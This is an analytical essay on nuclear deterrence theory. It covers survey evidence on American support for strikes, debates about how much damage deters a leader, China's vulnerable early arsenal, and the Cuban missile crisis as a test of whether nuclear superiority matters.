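If the answers reflect considered preferences, about two in five Americans had a break-even probability above 10 per cent in this scenario, and nearly one in four had one above 50 per cent. Americans who read the same story disagreed widely. With a 50 per cent chance of failure, 44 per cent of President Trump's supporters still preferred to strike, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else.

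In every version where the strike was preventive, most people preferred not to attack. But in another version, North Korea had also attacked a US Navy ship and killed 46 sailors, and 52 per cent wanted a massive conventional response, despite a reminder that North Korea could retaliate against the United States and South Korea. This supports the explanation that Boyd rejected, because the sailors' deaths seem to have made more people willing to risk an American city, even though the city was as valuable as before.

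Koch and Wells (2021) ran an experiment on support for a nuclear strike, also with a representative sample of Americans. According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), people were less likely to support the strike when the risk of nuclear retaliation was explicit. So the prospect of retaliation restrains some of the public but not everyone, as the drop from 41 to 23 per cent also suggests.

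No one dies if people answering an online survey are wrong, and they may know little about the weapons. When Haworth and colleagues did not tell respondents the odds of success, a third thought a conventional strike had at least a 75 per cent chance of destroying every North Korean nuclear weapon. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had said there was no conceivable way to do this from the air. A president would hear from people like Hecker before deciding, which is a reason to expect a president to be more cautious than the public.

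### Would foreign leaders feel the same?

In *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, Admiral Turner (2001) asked his audience to imagine a president announcing that he had eliminated the Russian nuclear threat and had lost only New York City. Turner did not think the public would call that a victory. He also described his plan to store warheads away from their missiles. The United States would begin by moving 1,000 warheads on its own initiative. Russian observers could count them but not stop the Americans from taking them back. If Russia did the same, each country might be down to about 1,000 warheads in four or five years, and the other six nuclear powers could then join.

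Turner wanted to act without a treaty because treaties were slow. He estimated that even if START II, the arms-reduction agreement then awaiting entry into force, took effect at once, the United States would still have 10,000 warheads at the end of 2007. Ross (2001), in *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, replied that the storage plan would come close to abolishing nuclear weapons.

Barnett accused Turner of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that foreign leaders must share one's conclusion because the reasoning behind it seems so sound. He found this odd in a former head of the CIA, since Americans need an intelligence agency largely because they cannot discover other people's intentions by examining their own.

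The charge is fair against the claim about a single bomb, but Turner was more careful in his talk than Barnett's summary suggests. He said Russia and China had a different psychology and culture and might accept more damage than the United States would. He still believed that "modest numbers" of explosions, rather than hundreds or thousands, would deter any country. This position is easier to defend, but it gives up the idea that one explosion would be unacceptable to every leader.

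Barnett agrees with Turner about Americans, and writes that the United States might never recover from a single nuclear explosion. But he has doubts about leaders such as Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qadhafi and Kim Jong-il. Qadhafi claimed that if Libya had possessed missiles able to reach New York, it would have fired them during the American air raid of 1986. Since Libya had no such missiles, his claim is weak evidence of what he would have done.

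Barnett's evidence on Saddam is mixed. He argues that Saddam let hundreds of thousands of Iraqis die under sanctions rather than comply with the United Nations, though later surveys have cast serious doubt on the report of child deaths that Barnett relies on. But Barnett also believes that American nuclear weapons dissuaded Saddam from using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, after the US secretary of state warned Iraq of "the most severe consequences". Saddam may have feared nuclear retaliation even if he was indifferent to his people's suffering. But he faced thousands of warheads, so his restraint does not show that one would have deterred him.

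Leaders may also care much more about some targets than others. Culp (2012), in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, notes that some officials under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush thought that only a threat to their own lives would deter certain leaders. Both administrations funded research on nuclear weapons that could destroy deep bunkers. Such a leader might tolerate one bomb on a distant city but would not tolerate one on his own shelter.

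### What countries endure in war

Barnett also notes that Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in 1918, Soviet Russia gave up 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry. These losses were similar in scale to those that American planners later threatened to inflict.

Brest-Litovsk is a poor comparison. The people in the lost territories were still alive, under other rulers. The Bolsheviks also signed because they could not stop an advancing German army, so they were giving way to force.

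The German and Japanese cases are more serious, and Wilson (2008), in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence*, bases a general argument on them. He thinks nuclear deterrence rests on the belief that destroying cities gives an attacker decisive leverage, and that history contradicts this belief. Between March and August 1945, American aircraft bombed 66 Japanese cities with conventional and incendiary weapons, and the first great raid on Tokyo killed an estimated 120,000 people. The historian Richard Frank found only two documented references to this campaign by any of the six men who effectively ruled Japan, although officials burned many records before the occupation began. The six did not meet to discuss surrender until three days after Hiroshima. In explaining Japan's surrender, Wilson, like a growing number of historians, gives more weight to the Soviet declaration of war than to the atomic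 bombs. He also cites an estimate that the Paraguayan War of the 1860s killed 58 per cent of Paraguay's civilians before it ended.

Culp replies that Wilson confuses surrendering with holding back from an attack. A government deciding whether to surrender has already suffered heavy losses and learned a good deal about its enemy, while one deciding whether to start a war knows less and can still have peace. Culp asks whether Japan's leaders, if a nuclear bomb had killed 700,000 people in Tokyo immediately after Pearl Harbor, would have reacted as they did in 1945, when they had already lost more than a million soldiers. He concedes that a hypothetical case like this cannot disprove Wilson's claim.

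He also points out that some of the rulers in Wilson's older examples had little reason to care about the dead. Wilson notes that cities in Khwarazm, a Central Asian empire, kept resisting after Genghis Khan destroyed several others. But the shah had only recently conquered the Persians who lived there, and he fled as the Mongols approached. In the Thirty Years' War, the Holy Roman Emperor was unlikely to surrender over the destruction of Magdeburg in 1631, because his own troops were besieging it.

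Culp is right about the main point. Wartime losses usually build up month by month, and at each stage a leader compares the next loss with defeat, occupation and perhaps his own execution. Japan's rulers endured the firebombing of 1945, but they might have called off the attack on Pearl Harbor if they had foreseen the firebombing in 1941. The losses a country can endure are therefore a poor measure of what its leaders would have risked beforehand.

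Wilson anticipated the objection that people might accept losses in war that they would never risk in peacetime. He answered that terrorists also threaten civilians in peacetime and seldom get what they want. He relied on a study of 28 terrorist groups by the political scientist Max Abrahms, which found that the groups achieved their policy goals only 7 per cent of the time. But terrorists kill people to make a government change its policy, which is compellence. A deterrer has not yet killed anyone and asks only that the other side not attack.

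Wilson's other answer, that peacetime is not always calm, is better. His examples are the war fever of August 1914 and the fury in the United States after 11 September 2001. The survey responses to the deaths of 46 sailors suggest this too.

Boyd quotes a more relevant historical argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They say that wars always begin with at least one country taking a tremendous risk, often a bigger one than the prospect of losing a city, and they cite the outbreak of both world wars. Boyd replies that they had to go back seven decades for examples. The lack of recent examples could mean that nuclear weapons have made leaders cautious, but it could also mean that nobody has wanted such a war. The leaders of 1914 and 1939 also may not have foreseen losses on the scale their countries suffered. If they didn't, they were overconfident rather than tolerant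 of damage, and overconfident leaders may also be hard to deter.

Wilson disagrees with Bundy less than his title implies. He accepts that large nuclear arsenals made both superpowers cautious, and he thinks small forces that can survive an attack are enough to prevent a nuclear attack.

### A fifth of the Soviet population

If one explosion were enough, American planners in the 1960s were asking for far more than they needed. McNamara's standard of "assured destruction" also changed, and Barnett calls it a "rubber ruler". In 1965 the Pentagon wanted to be able to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 it wanted only a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The Soviet Union had about 235 million people then, so even the lowest of these figures meant about 47 million deaths.

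Barnett explains that the Pentagon lowered the requirement because better Soviet weapons would leave fewer American ones to retaliate with. The Pentagon was adjusting its definition of "enough" to what its forces could do. It had not discovered that Soviet leaders were more sensitive to losses than it had thought.

The actual war plans had even less to do with what might deter anyone. Culp describes SIOP-62, the American plan of the early 1960s, which would have used nearly 3,300 weapons. A contemporary estimate was that it would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 82 per cent of the country's buildings. The scholar Lynn Eden found that the planners had started with the weapons available and then chosen targets for them. In the early 1970s, their successors considered making deterrence a stated purpose of the plan and decided against it.

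The case for assured destruction rested on caution, so the size of these figures is not evidence that Soviet leaders would have tolerated the loss of Leningrad. A planner who does not know how much damage an enemy would accept can choose an amount that nobody could accept. This may waste money, but choosing too little may lead to war.

Some Indian and Chinese strategists think much less destruction would be enough to deter an attack. Among the Indian analysts Boyd cites, Swaran Singh would target five Chinese cities, Sujit Dutta thinks the ability to destroy three would deter China, and K. Subrahmanyam wrote that one bomb on one city is unacceptable. The Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang thinks a devastating counter-attack on one or two big American cities would be enough to make an attacker pause. Like the Pentagon's percentages, these are guesses about what another country's leaders would accept.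 Strategists in countries with small arsenals have a reason to guess low, just as American planners with thousands of warheads had a reason to guess high.

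## Did uncertain retaliation protect China's early arsenal?

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, and for decades afterwards it had a small force that a first strike might have destroyed completely. The fact that nobody attacked this force is consistent with Waltz's view that even a low probability of retaliation would deter a superpower, but does not establish it, because nobody bombed China's nuclear plants in the years before the test either, when China had no bomb to retaliate with. Whether the arsenal made a difference depends on what the possible attackers believed about it and what other reasons they had not to attack.

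### How uncertain is enough?

In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang (2013) asks how much doubt an attacker needs before it holds back. Devin Hagerty, who introduced the term "first-strike uncertainty" in a study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, thought that a seed of doubt about destroying all the victim's weapons was enough. Wu treats this uncertainty as the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation, which is the p of the earlier calculation. The threshold he is looking for is the break-even probability. He assumes that p rose from just above zero as China's force improved, and looks for the point at which leaders in each country began to believe that China could hit back, without putting a number on the threshold.

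By his definition, a state has assured retaliation only if some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack on an ordinary day and could then be fired. He lists four ways to achieve this: building a huge number of weapons, keeping at least one very quiet submarine at sea, holding missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, or keeping mobile missiles moving at random. When he wrote, China was doing none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and it stored most of the warheads away from the missiles.

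China relied on hiding its missiles. Crews kept mobile missiles in underground facilities in peacetime and would drive them to camouflaged sites if China had warning of an attack. On the road, they stopped and covered the missiles whenever a satellite was due overhead. But a DF-21 missile unit needed six vehicles and could fire only from sites surveyed beforehand, so an enemy could prevent a launch by destroying all those sites, without finding the missiles.

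Lieber and Press argued that the United States could disarm China, while Avery Goldstein argued that China's weak force created enough doubt to deter. Wu takes a position between these two views. He thinks Lieber and Press assume perfect intelligence and Goldstein is too optimistic.

### Before the bomb, 1963–64

In July 1963, President Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a limited ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

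The Johnson administration took up the question again the next year. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political harm or high military risks. On 15 September 1964, the president's chief advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its nuclear plants without provocation. They left open a strike if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason, and joint action with the Soviet Union if it was willing. McGeorge Bundy recorded the decision and sounded out the Soviet ambassador later that month, without success.

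Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain the decision not to attack, since China had no bomb yet. The Americans expected to gain little by attacking and lose little by waiting, and they remembered fighting Chinese troops in Korea. They also had incomplete knowledge of the targets. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the one tested in October used uranium.

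This case sets a baseline for the later ones. A much stronger state considered a preventive strike, faced no risk of nuclear retaliation from its target, and still decided against it.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969, China had some H-6 bombers and a few DF-2 missiles. The improved DF-2 had a range of 1,250 kilometres, enough to reach several cities in the Soviet Far East. The H-6 could in theory reach Moscow on a one-way flight.

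Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in March 1969, and over the summer the Soviet Union began to hint at nuclear war. On 18 August, a mid-level Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Later that month, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which may be done to get all aircraft ready at once. An editorial in *Pravda* warned of the weapons a war with China would involve, and in September Victor Louis, a journalist and KGB agent, suggested in a London newspaper that an attack on the nuclear facilities was possible. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, had urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons without restriction to end the Chinese threat for good.

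China's leaders took this very seriously. Most of them left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert, including the missile force. Wu wrote in 2013 that this was the only time China had put its nuclear forces on alert.

Waltz might count the case as a success because the Soviet Union did not attack, but the surviving testimony gives other reasons for Soviet restraint. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw estimates in Soviet military intelligence in the early 1970s, recalled that the Soviets did not fear China's nuclear potential at the time. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that a large nuclear strike would inevitably mean world war and that a "surgical" one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. He worried about hundreds of millions of hostile people across a long border, and that other countries might join the war.

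China's leaders did not appeal to nuclear retaliation either. On 11 September, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that China would resist a preventive war "to the end", which meant a people's war of mass resistance. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, had called the H-6 bomber clumsy, slow and vulnerable. He thought the DF-2 missile would help train troops and could at least "embolden ourselves".

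They had good reason to be modest. The Cultural Revolution had thrown the missile force, known as the Second Artillery, into chaos. In July 1967, the army appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command it but did not tell him, and he still did not know when his opponents denounced him 43 days later.

Wu concludes that a little uncertainty is not enough to deter an attack. The case damages Waltz's second premise, that no attacker can rule out retaliation, more than his third, that a small chance of it is enough. If Shlykov is right, Soviet officials seem to have treated a 2 or 5 per cent chance of losing Vladivostok as zero instead of worrying about it. A leader who does that is not deterred, even if an outside analyst would say he should be.

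The evidence is thin because Shevchenko and Shlykov were recalling events years later. The Soviet leaders may also have been bluffing to push China into negotiations, in which case nothing had to deter them from attacking. Their question to the Americans could have been part of the bluff, or it could mean that they cared more about the American reaction than about anything China could do with its bombers.

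### What had changed by 1974

In the early 1970s, American officials also thought they might be able to disarm China. Henry Kissinger told a National Security Council meeting in August 1971 that the United States had no such capability against the Soviet Union, but "we do have some against China".

Three years later, a US intelligence estimate credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". The reason was the DF-3, a new missile that China had begun to deploy in 1971. It had a range of 2,650 kilometres and did not need a fixed launch site. However, crews had to stand the missile up before loading its liquid fuel, and at first they needed at least four hours to prepare it. China had only about 25 in the mid-1970s.

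Wu infers that foreign leaders believe a state can retaliate once it has mobile missiles in range of an enemy's homeland or overseas bases and makes some effort to hide them. He was surprised that the threshold was so low. He advises new nuclear states that testing a bomb and a missile will not protect them from a disarming strike, because they are in the greatest danger until they can move and hide their weapons.

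His evidence is better for American opinion than for Soviet opinion. The 1974 estimate records what Americans thought China could do to the Soviet Union. For the Soviet view, he relies mainly on a 1994 article by a Russian colonel, Viktor Stefashin, who dated the first substantial Chinese nuclear force to 1974. The American estimate also does not show whether China's missiles affected American decisions. By 1974 Nixon had visited Beijing, and the United States had little reason to attack China regardless of its missiles.

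In China, confidence came about ten years later. Zhou warned in the 1970s that the Second Artillery might become an "empty shell". Very few of its regiments could launch a missile without technicians from the factories or test ranges, and none did so until March 1977. Every year, when experienced soldiers left the army, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months. It solved this problem only around 1980, by training recruits in a separate unit. In 1984 it went on combat duty, and Chinese officials began to speak of their ability to strike back.

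For about a decade, the Soviet Union and the United States were apparently impressed by missiles that most Chinese crews could not fire on their own. Wu explains that spies and satellites can find a missile much more easily than they can judge its crew's competence, so a cautious government assumes that every deployed missile works. He thinks this makes war less likely, because each side knows its own weaknesses and overestimates the other's strength. He also quotes Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, who reckoned that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

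China had this advantage only as long as it kept the secret. One well-placed informant could have told Moscow that the missiles were close to useless for half of each year, and Moscow could then have waited for those months to attack.

### Wu's exchange model

None of this shows how likely retaliation was. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, estimated that likelihood using a simplified model of a nuclear exchange for a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010.

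In 1984 China had about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s. Around 2000, its only land-based missiles that could reach the continental United States were about twenty DF-5s in silos. By 2010 it also had the DF-31 and DF-31A, which were solid-fuelled and could travel by road.

For a missile in a silo, a calculation like this begins with the chance that one attacking warhead destroys it. The usual formula is

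chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²),

where r is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and c is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. A harder silo makes r smaller, and a more accurate warhead makes c smaller. If r is one and a half times c, the chance is 79 per cent, before allowing for warheads that fail to work.

The results in the table are illustrative and are not Wu's. In these examples, each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo that the attacker knows about, and all outcomes are independent.

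| Attack | Expected surviving missiles | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 silos, all known, two warheads each | 0.8 | 44% |
| 40 silos, all known, two warheads each | 1.6 | 20% |
| 20 silos, each with a 10% chance of escaping notice, two warheads at each known silo | 2.7 | 5% |
| The same 20 silos, four warheads at each known silo | 2.0 | 12% |

Here, giving each silo a one-in-ten chance of escaping notice helps the defender more than doubling the number of silos, and finding the hidden silos helps the attacker more than doubling its warheads. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, make the same argument about the real forces. They put the American stockpile at 5,244 warheads and the Chinese one at 500. They think that changing either number by half would make little difference to how many Chinese weapons survive, and that American intelligence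 matters more.

The survival of mobile missiles depends mainly on where they are when the attack comes. Wu assumed that China would send them from their garrisons to underground forward sites in a crisis, which gives the attacker several chances to detect them. Missiles in the same garrison are also likely to be destroyed together, so the average number of survivors can make a force look much safer than it is. If 24 missiles each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving, an average of 1.2 survive. The chance that none survives is 29 per cent if their fates are independent, but 81 per cent if they sit in four garrisons that each survive or are destroyed as a whole.

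Li and Wu also consider missile defence. The United States has between 44 and 64 interceptors for homeland defence, and if it fires four at each incoming warhead, 64 are enough to engage sixteen. That would make little difference against China's whole arsenal but could matter a great deal against its surviving warheads. If each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of a hit, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 48 per cent if ten survive and 12 per cent if two survive.

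Wu found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured", and inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The 1984 case stands out because, by his earlier account, Chinese leaders became confident that year that they could strike back. Either they were content with a doubtful chance of retaliation, or they did not realise how doubtful it was.

The result depends heavily on how much warning China gets. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies Wu's model to China's 2025 forces and to a larger force projected for 2035. On an ordinary day, very few mobile missiles would survive in either year. With the 2035 force on high alert, up to 22 launchers might survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

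This may also explain why Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from separate calculations. She found that the United States and China were vulnerable to each other, although the United States might be able to reduce its risk under some conditions. She tested whether either side could be sure of disarming the other in the conditions of a likely conflict, when missiles would probably have left their garrisons. Assured retaliation, as Wu defined it in 2013, must by contrast survive a surprise attack in peacetime. A leader considering such an attack should therefore expect a much lower chance of retaliation than a leader in a crisis over Taiwan.

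### Why China's leaders accepted the risk

Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), describe a force vulnerable in almost every respect. They estimate that China had about 75 warheads ten years after its first test and perhaps 151 in 1985. It had no early warning of missile attack and no medium- or long-range air defences around its launch sites. Its communications relied mainly on radios that a first strike could disable. Its only missile submarine never went on patrol before a refit in the mid-1990s.

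They offer two explanations. The first is that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter nuclear attack and resist coercion, and had no interest in using them to win battles. The two leaders thought a small number of survivable weapons would be enough, but never defined "survivable" or said how much damage an enemy would find unacceptable. The second is that nobody was in a position to raise these questions. The Cultural Revolution left the army without the expertise to work out a nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s, secrecy kept most officials out of the discussion, and officers did not question Mao's or Deng's views.

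Fravel and Medeiros call the Chinese approach assured retaliation, whereas Wu argues that China accepted uncertain retaliation. These descriptions are partly about different things, since a government can aim for a force that is sure to survive and still spend thirty years without one. Wu's best evidence is that China could have made its weapons safer from attack by keeping them on alert, and chose not to. It stored warheads away from missiles, which protects against accidents and unauthorised launches, because its leaders cared more about political control than about the weapons' survival. Nie spoke only of having "the rudimentary means of counter strike".

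Chinese leaders probably did not think a slight chance of retaliation was protecting them. If they had, they would not have evacuated Beijing in 1969. Even in 1978, Deng said he was not worried about a Soviet invasion because China had a vast territory, a large population and long experience of protracted war. He described its few atomic bombs as symbolic. Chinese leaders could accept a doubtful nuclear deterrent partly because they were counting on China's size and experience of protracted war, which a small country could not easily copy.

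### The search for assured retaliation

Later Chinese governments worked to make retaliation more certain. In the summer of 1995, China completed the "Great Wall Project", a system of underground missile sites, after more than ten years of construction. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, judged that China came close to having a survivable force when it deployed mobile intercontinental missiles in the mid-2000s. In 2020 a retired senior colonel said that two decades of work had ensured that the military could answer a nuclear attack (Liu 2020, *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*).

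According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), the Chinese analysts Li and Nie worried that submarines firing from close to China would give mobile missiles less time to escape. They also thought that a massive first strike combined with missile defences could make Chinese leaders doubt whether they could retaliate. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) reports that many Chinese authors think the balance that once allowed a small deterrent has become more fragile, and that Beijing can no longer be confident of deterring others. By contrast, Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* argues that a very small number of deliverable warheads is enough to deter, even though the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030.

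In a talk for the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty* seminar, Wu said that China would probably have to improve its forces, and perhaps enlarge them, just to maintain its existing level of deterrence. As American sensors, warheads and interceptors improve, the same Chinese force has a smaller chance of retaliating. That would not matter if any chance at all were enough to deter, so China's spending on this effort suggests that it thinks the size of the chance matters. A believer in the strong version of existential deterrence could instead attribute the effort to prestige, or to generals who want more missiles, but Wu's explanation is simpler.

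## Does the balance of forces matter once both sides might retaliate?

If any chance of retaliation is enough to deter, extra warheads should give the stronger side no advantage once its rival might be able to hit back. This is the fourth premise of existential deterrence. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-documented test of this premise. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, and Kennedy secretly recorded most of his advisers' discussions.

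### Cuba, October 1962

The United States had roughly 25,000 nuclear warheads at the time and could deliver thousands of them to the Soviet Union by missile, submarine and bomber. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report by Preble and Ruiz (2026), puts the Soviet total at about 3,350, many of which could not reach the United States. Soviet forces had brought 158 warheads to Cuba, and 95 to 100 were ready for use. But about 80 were for cruise missiles that the Soviets could have used only against an invasion, and only six to eight of the medium-range missiles that threatened American cities were operational.

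On the evening of 16 October, the first day of the discussions, Kennedy asked what difference the missiles made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". After the crisis, he told McNamara that even the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". Waltz read the crisis the same way. He thought even if an air strike could destroy 90 per cent of the missiles, retaliation by the other 10 per cent was unacceptable to Americans.

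However, expecting 10 per cent of the missiles to survive is very different from expecting a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. American intelligence estimated sixteen to twenty-four missiles. If each had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived was 81 per cent with sixteen missiles and 92 per cent with twenty-four. The main doubt was whether the missiles were ready and whether anybody would fire them. So Cuba is a poor illustration of Waltz's claim that a low probability of retaliation is enough to deter.

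Kennedy's question also supports Waltz's argument less when read in context. In the same meeting, Kennedy said that the risks would grow if he did nothing after publicly warning Khrushchev not to put offensive weapons in Cuba, and he called the dispute "a political struggle as much as military". He thought the missiles changed the military position very little, yet he was prepared to risk a war to remove them.

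### Who wanted to attack?

*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (Kim and Martín, 2021) follows five men through four meetings between 16 and 20 October: Kennedy, McNamara, Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons throughout, so the researchers reasoned that if possession alone were enough to deter, none of the five should have wanted to use force against Soviet bases.

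At first, Kennedy and most of his advisers favored attacking the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On the first morning, Kennedy said that the United States was certainly going to "take out these missiles". McNamara would support an air strike only if the missiles were not yet operational. By the evening, intelligence officers thought the missiles would take about two weeks to be ready, and McNamara backed a massive strike of around 700 sorties a day. Almost everybody else leaned the same way, but Kennedy preferred a smaller strike, which he thought would be easier to justify.

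On 20 October, the CIA reported that about eight missiles were ready to fire. McNamara now wanted a naval blockade, as did Rusk, and Kennedy chose one. Bundy and Taylor still wanted to attack. Taylor had admitted that even the largest strike could not guarantee complete success, but he expected the Soviets to respond with conventional bombing at most. The attack might have left the Soviets able to destroy a city, and Bundy wrote seven years later that losing even one would be a catastrophic blunder.

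Kim and Martín conclude that nuclear weapons restrain an opponent only when he sees a feasible way for their owner to use them. Before 20 October, most of the advisers treated the chance of Soviet nuclear retaliation as close to zero, much as Soviet officials apparently treated the chance of Chinese retaliation in 1969. McNamara, the main exception, worried that Soviet officers in Cuba might control the warheads and fire them if attacked, whatever Moscow wanted.

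The study shows what the men recommended more clearly than why. Only McNamara clearly explained his change of mind, and the advisers had other reasons for caution. Under Secretary of State George Ball compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, feared the consequences of killing many Russians. An adviser can also argue for an attack more easily than a president can order one. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that any chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, because several well-informed people were willing to risk it.

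### Did American superiority help?

Marc Trachtenberg, the historian who disputed Waltz's fourth premise, reviewed a later edition of Waltz's argument in "Waltzing to Armageddon", published in *The National Interest*. He accepts that fear of the surviving missiles restrained the Americans but thinks the effect was "far from absolute". Rusk had said at the outset that the crisis "could well lead to general war", and the government went ahead anyway. Trachtenberg believes that without a settlement the United States would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of October, even though it believed some of the missiles were operational.

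Trachtenberg also thinks the Americans could afford to be firm because they were ahead. Until about 1963, they believed that if they struck quickly and hard enough, the United States might escape really massive destruction, while the Soviet Union would not survive as a functioning society. Eisenhower had assumed that a war in Europe would be nuclear and that the United States would have to use everything it had. He did not expect anybody to win, but said "we just don't want to lose worse than we have to". Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet Union was too far behind to answer the blockade of Cuba with a blockade of Berlin.

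Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, agreed. "Our nuclear preponderance was essential," he said later, and he thought it had made the Russians back off. Preble and Ruiz reply that Kennedy did not act as if he felt he had the upper hand. He sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy kept the offer secret even from his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, so for decades most people believed that the Soviets had simply given in. Preble and Ruiz discount what Dillon and Rusk said about the crisis, arguing that neither man knew about the trade. Dillon did not know, but Rusk had helped to devise the offer.

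Kennedy's words and concessions are good evidence that superiority did not make him feel safe, but they do not show that it was useless, because Khrushchev may have been even more frightened. To find out, one would need to know why Khrushchev left Berlin alone, which White House recordings can't settle. In an earlier article, *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), Trachtenberg concluded that the balance had mattered in 1962, but that one can infer little from this about what policy a government should follow.

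### Exploiting the other side's fear

Trachtenberg's deeper objection is to Waltz's framing of the problem, in which an attacker decides whether to start a war and a defender may retaliate. Many wars do not begin like this. In 1939, Hitler did not intend to start a war with Britain. Each side wanted the other to back down over Poland, and neither did. It is not obvious which of them nuclear weapons would have deterred.

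The roles were unclear in 1962 as well. Kennedy issued his warnings in September, the second one two days before the first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on the 15th, so in Washington the warnings looked like deterrence. But Kim and Martín point out that Khrushchev had already ordered the deployment. To him, the warnings were demands to reverse something he was already doing, which is compellence.

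Suppose Waltz is right that any risk of nuclear war is enough to make a state give way on anything less than its vital interests. A rival who knows this can make a demand, threaten war and expect to win without risk. Both sides can reason this way, and each may then refuse to back down because it is sure the other will. Rusk remarked in 1961 that persuading both sides that neither would fight was one of the quickest ways to have a nuclear war.

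Trachtenberg does not expect real leaders to be so confident. He thinks each side would accept some risk to avoid being pushed around, and would know that the other was doing the same. Disputes would become what Schelling called "contests in risk-taking", in which the side more willing to risk war wins. Each side may think that being slightly tougher will make the other back down, and there is no natural stopping point.

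The break-even probability applies here too, with backing down in place of waiting. With the earlier values (1 for winning, a loss of 100 from nuclear war and 0 for backing down), a state should stand firm if the risk of war is below about 1 per cent. If a larger arsenal would halve the state's own losses, it can accept a risk of about 2 per cent. Superiority helps, but the stakes can easily matter more. A weaker state that still expects to lose 100 but cares ten times as much about the dispute can accept a risk of about 9 per cent.

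Leaders also cannot set the risk precisely. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to Preble and Ruiz, its commander thought that war had begun and ordered the crew to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to consent. The American lead of thousands of warheads made no difference to this decision.

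Trachtenberg accepts Waltz's view that the balance of forces matters little once both sides have invulnerable forces, but he thinks this makes the world more dangerous, because recklessness then becomes an advantage in disputes. When one side is clearly ahead, both have a better idea of who will have to give way. He notes that Soviet foreign policy became harsher after the country's first nuclear test in 1949, which counts against Waltz's claim that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state cautious.

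The years after 1963 are a problem for Trachtenberg's argument, because the United States lost its clear superiority and yet relations between the superpowers became more stable. He attributes this to the political understandings they had reached by the end of that year, and thinks a crisis over Berlin could have been very dangerous without them. This is plausible, but fear of nuclear war may be one reason they reached those understandings. American superiority was also dangerous because, on Trachtenberg's account, it might have made a major nuclear attack on the Soviet Union seem the least bad option in a showdown over Berlin.

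A state defending what it already has may be harder to exploit than his argument suggests. It can often leave things as they are, so its rival has to take the next step, and it may care more about keeping its territory than the rival does about taking it. This is one reason to expect nuclear weapons to work better for deterrence than for compellence.

### Do superior states win more crises?

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by counting cases. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that a state with a larger arsenal than its opponent expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks and is more likely to win a crisis. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other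 states. All three extended their work in later books. The table shows what they counted.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, 1946–2001 | 210 threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear threatener against non-nuclear |
| Success | Victory in the crisis | The target met every demand and the threatener used no force |
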